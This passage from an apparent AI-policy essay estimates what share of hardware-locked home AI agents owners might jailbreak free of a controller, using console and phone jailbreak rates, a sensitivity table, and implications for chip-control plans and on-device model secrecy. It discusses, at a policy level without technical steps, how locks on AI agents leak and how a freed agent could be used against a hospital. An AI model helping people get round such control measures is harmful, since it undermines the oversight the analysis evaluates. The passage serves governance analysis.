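One way to estimate the share of all agents' usefulness that ends up outside the controller's reach is to multiply the share of devices with a usable break, the share of those devices' owners who apply it, and the share of an agent's value that survives the break.

As an illustration, imagine 100 million locked agents in people's homes. Say that 20% of the devices have a usable break, somewhat more than the 13% of Switch consoles that Nintendo had sold when its flaw came out. Say that 10% of their owners apply it, roughly the share of iPhone owners who had jailbroken around 2010. Nobody knows how much of a freed agent's value would survive, so take half. Then

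20% × 10% × 50% = 1%

Two million owners would have freed their agents, and together those agents would be as useful as one million undamaged ones.

The first two shares are very uncertain. The table varies both and keeps the surviving value at 50%.

| Devices with a usable break | 1% of owners apply it | 10% apply it | 50% apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
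| 80% | 0.4% | 4% | 20% |

The largest result is 2,000 times the smallest, so we can't use the estimate to predict how many agents owners would free. But success depends heavily on the controller's goal. A controller who could accept losing 1.5% of agents would succeed in six of the nine cases, while one who had to stop every owner would fail in all nine, because even the smallest result, 0.01%, means 20,000 freed agents.

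The shares also aren't independent, so multiplying them can give the wrong result. People who want a jailbreak look for devices that can be jailbroken, as some did when they bought old PlayStation 5 consoles on eBay. If the keenest 10% of all owners got hold of the vulnerable devices in the middle case, 10% of agents would be free instead of 2%, and the result would be 5% instead of 1%. The result could also be lower than the multiplication suggests, because far fewer people would bother to free an agent that kept only a tenth of its value.

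### Everyone, or most people?

The main proposals for controlling AI chips can tolerate some leakage. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the plan would let the United States be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were at sites it could audit, and China would know where almost all of America's were. The remainder is presumably acceptable because training a leading model would take, by the plan's own estimate, the computing power of 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, linked together.

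*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) likewise proposes to limit the scale of training while preserving access to current AI applications. A few million jailbroken home agents would hardly matter for goals like these.

They would matter a great deal to a government that feared what one person could do with one agent, such as attacking a hospital's computers. Stopping 99.98% of owners would still leave those 20,000 freed agents. Their owners wouldn't be a random sample, because someone planning an attack would have an unusually strong reason to get past the lock. Most of the people it stopped would never have done anything dangerous. The average owner's lack of interest kept many consoles and phones locked, but it would give such a government very little protection.

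Like a console maker, a company that only wants to sell subscriptions can tolerate a few percent of owners not paying, as long as the rest find jailbreaking too much trouble.

But that company would have a different problem if it put a secret model on its customers' devices. An owner who jailbroke just one device could copy the model and publish it, and then anyone with suitable hardware could run it without jailbreaking anything. Nintendo already has this problem with game data copied from the Switch 2. To keep its model secret, the company would need the lock to hold on every device it sold, which is a good reason to keep the best models on servers, where customers have no physical access to the chip.
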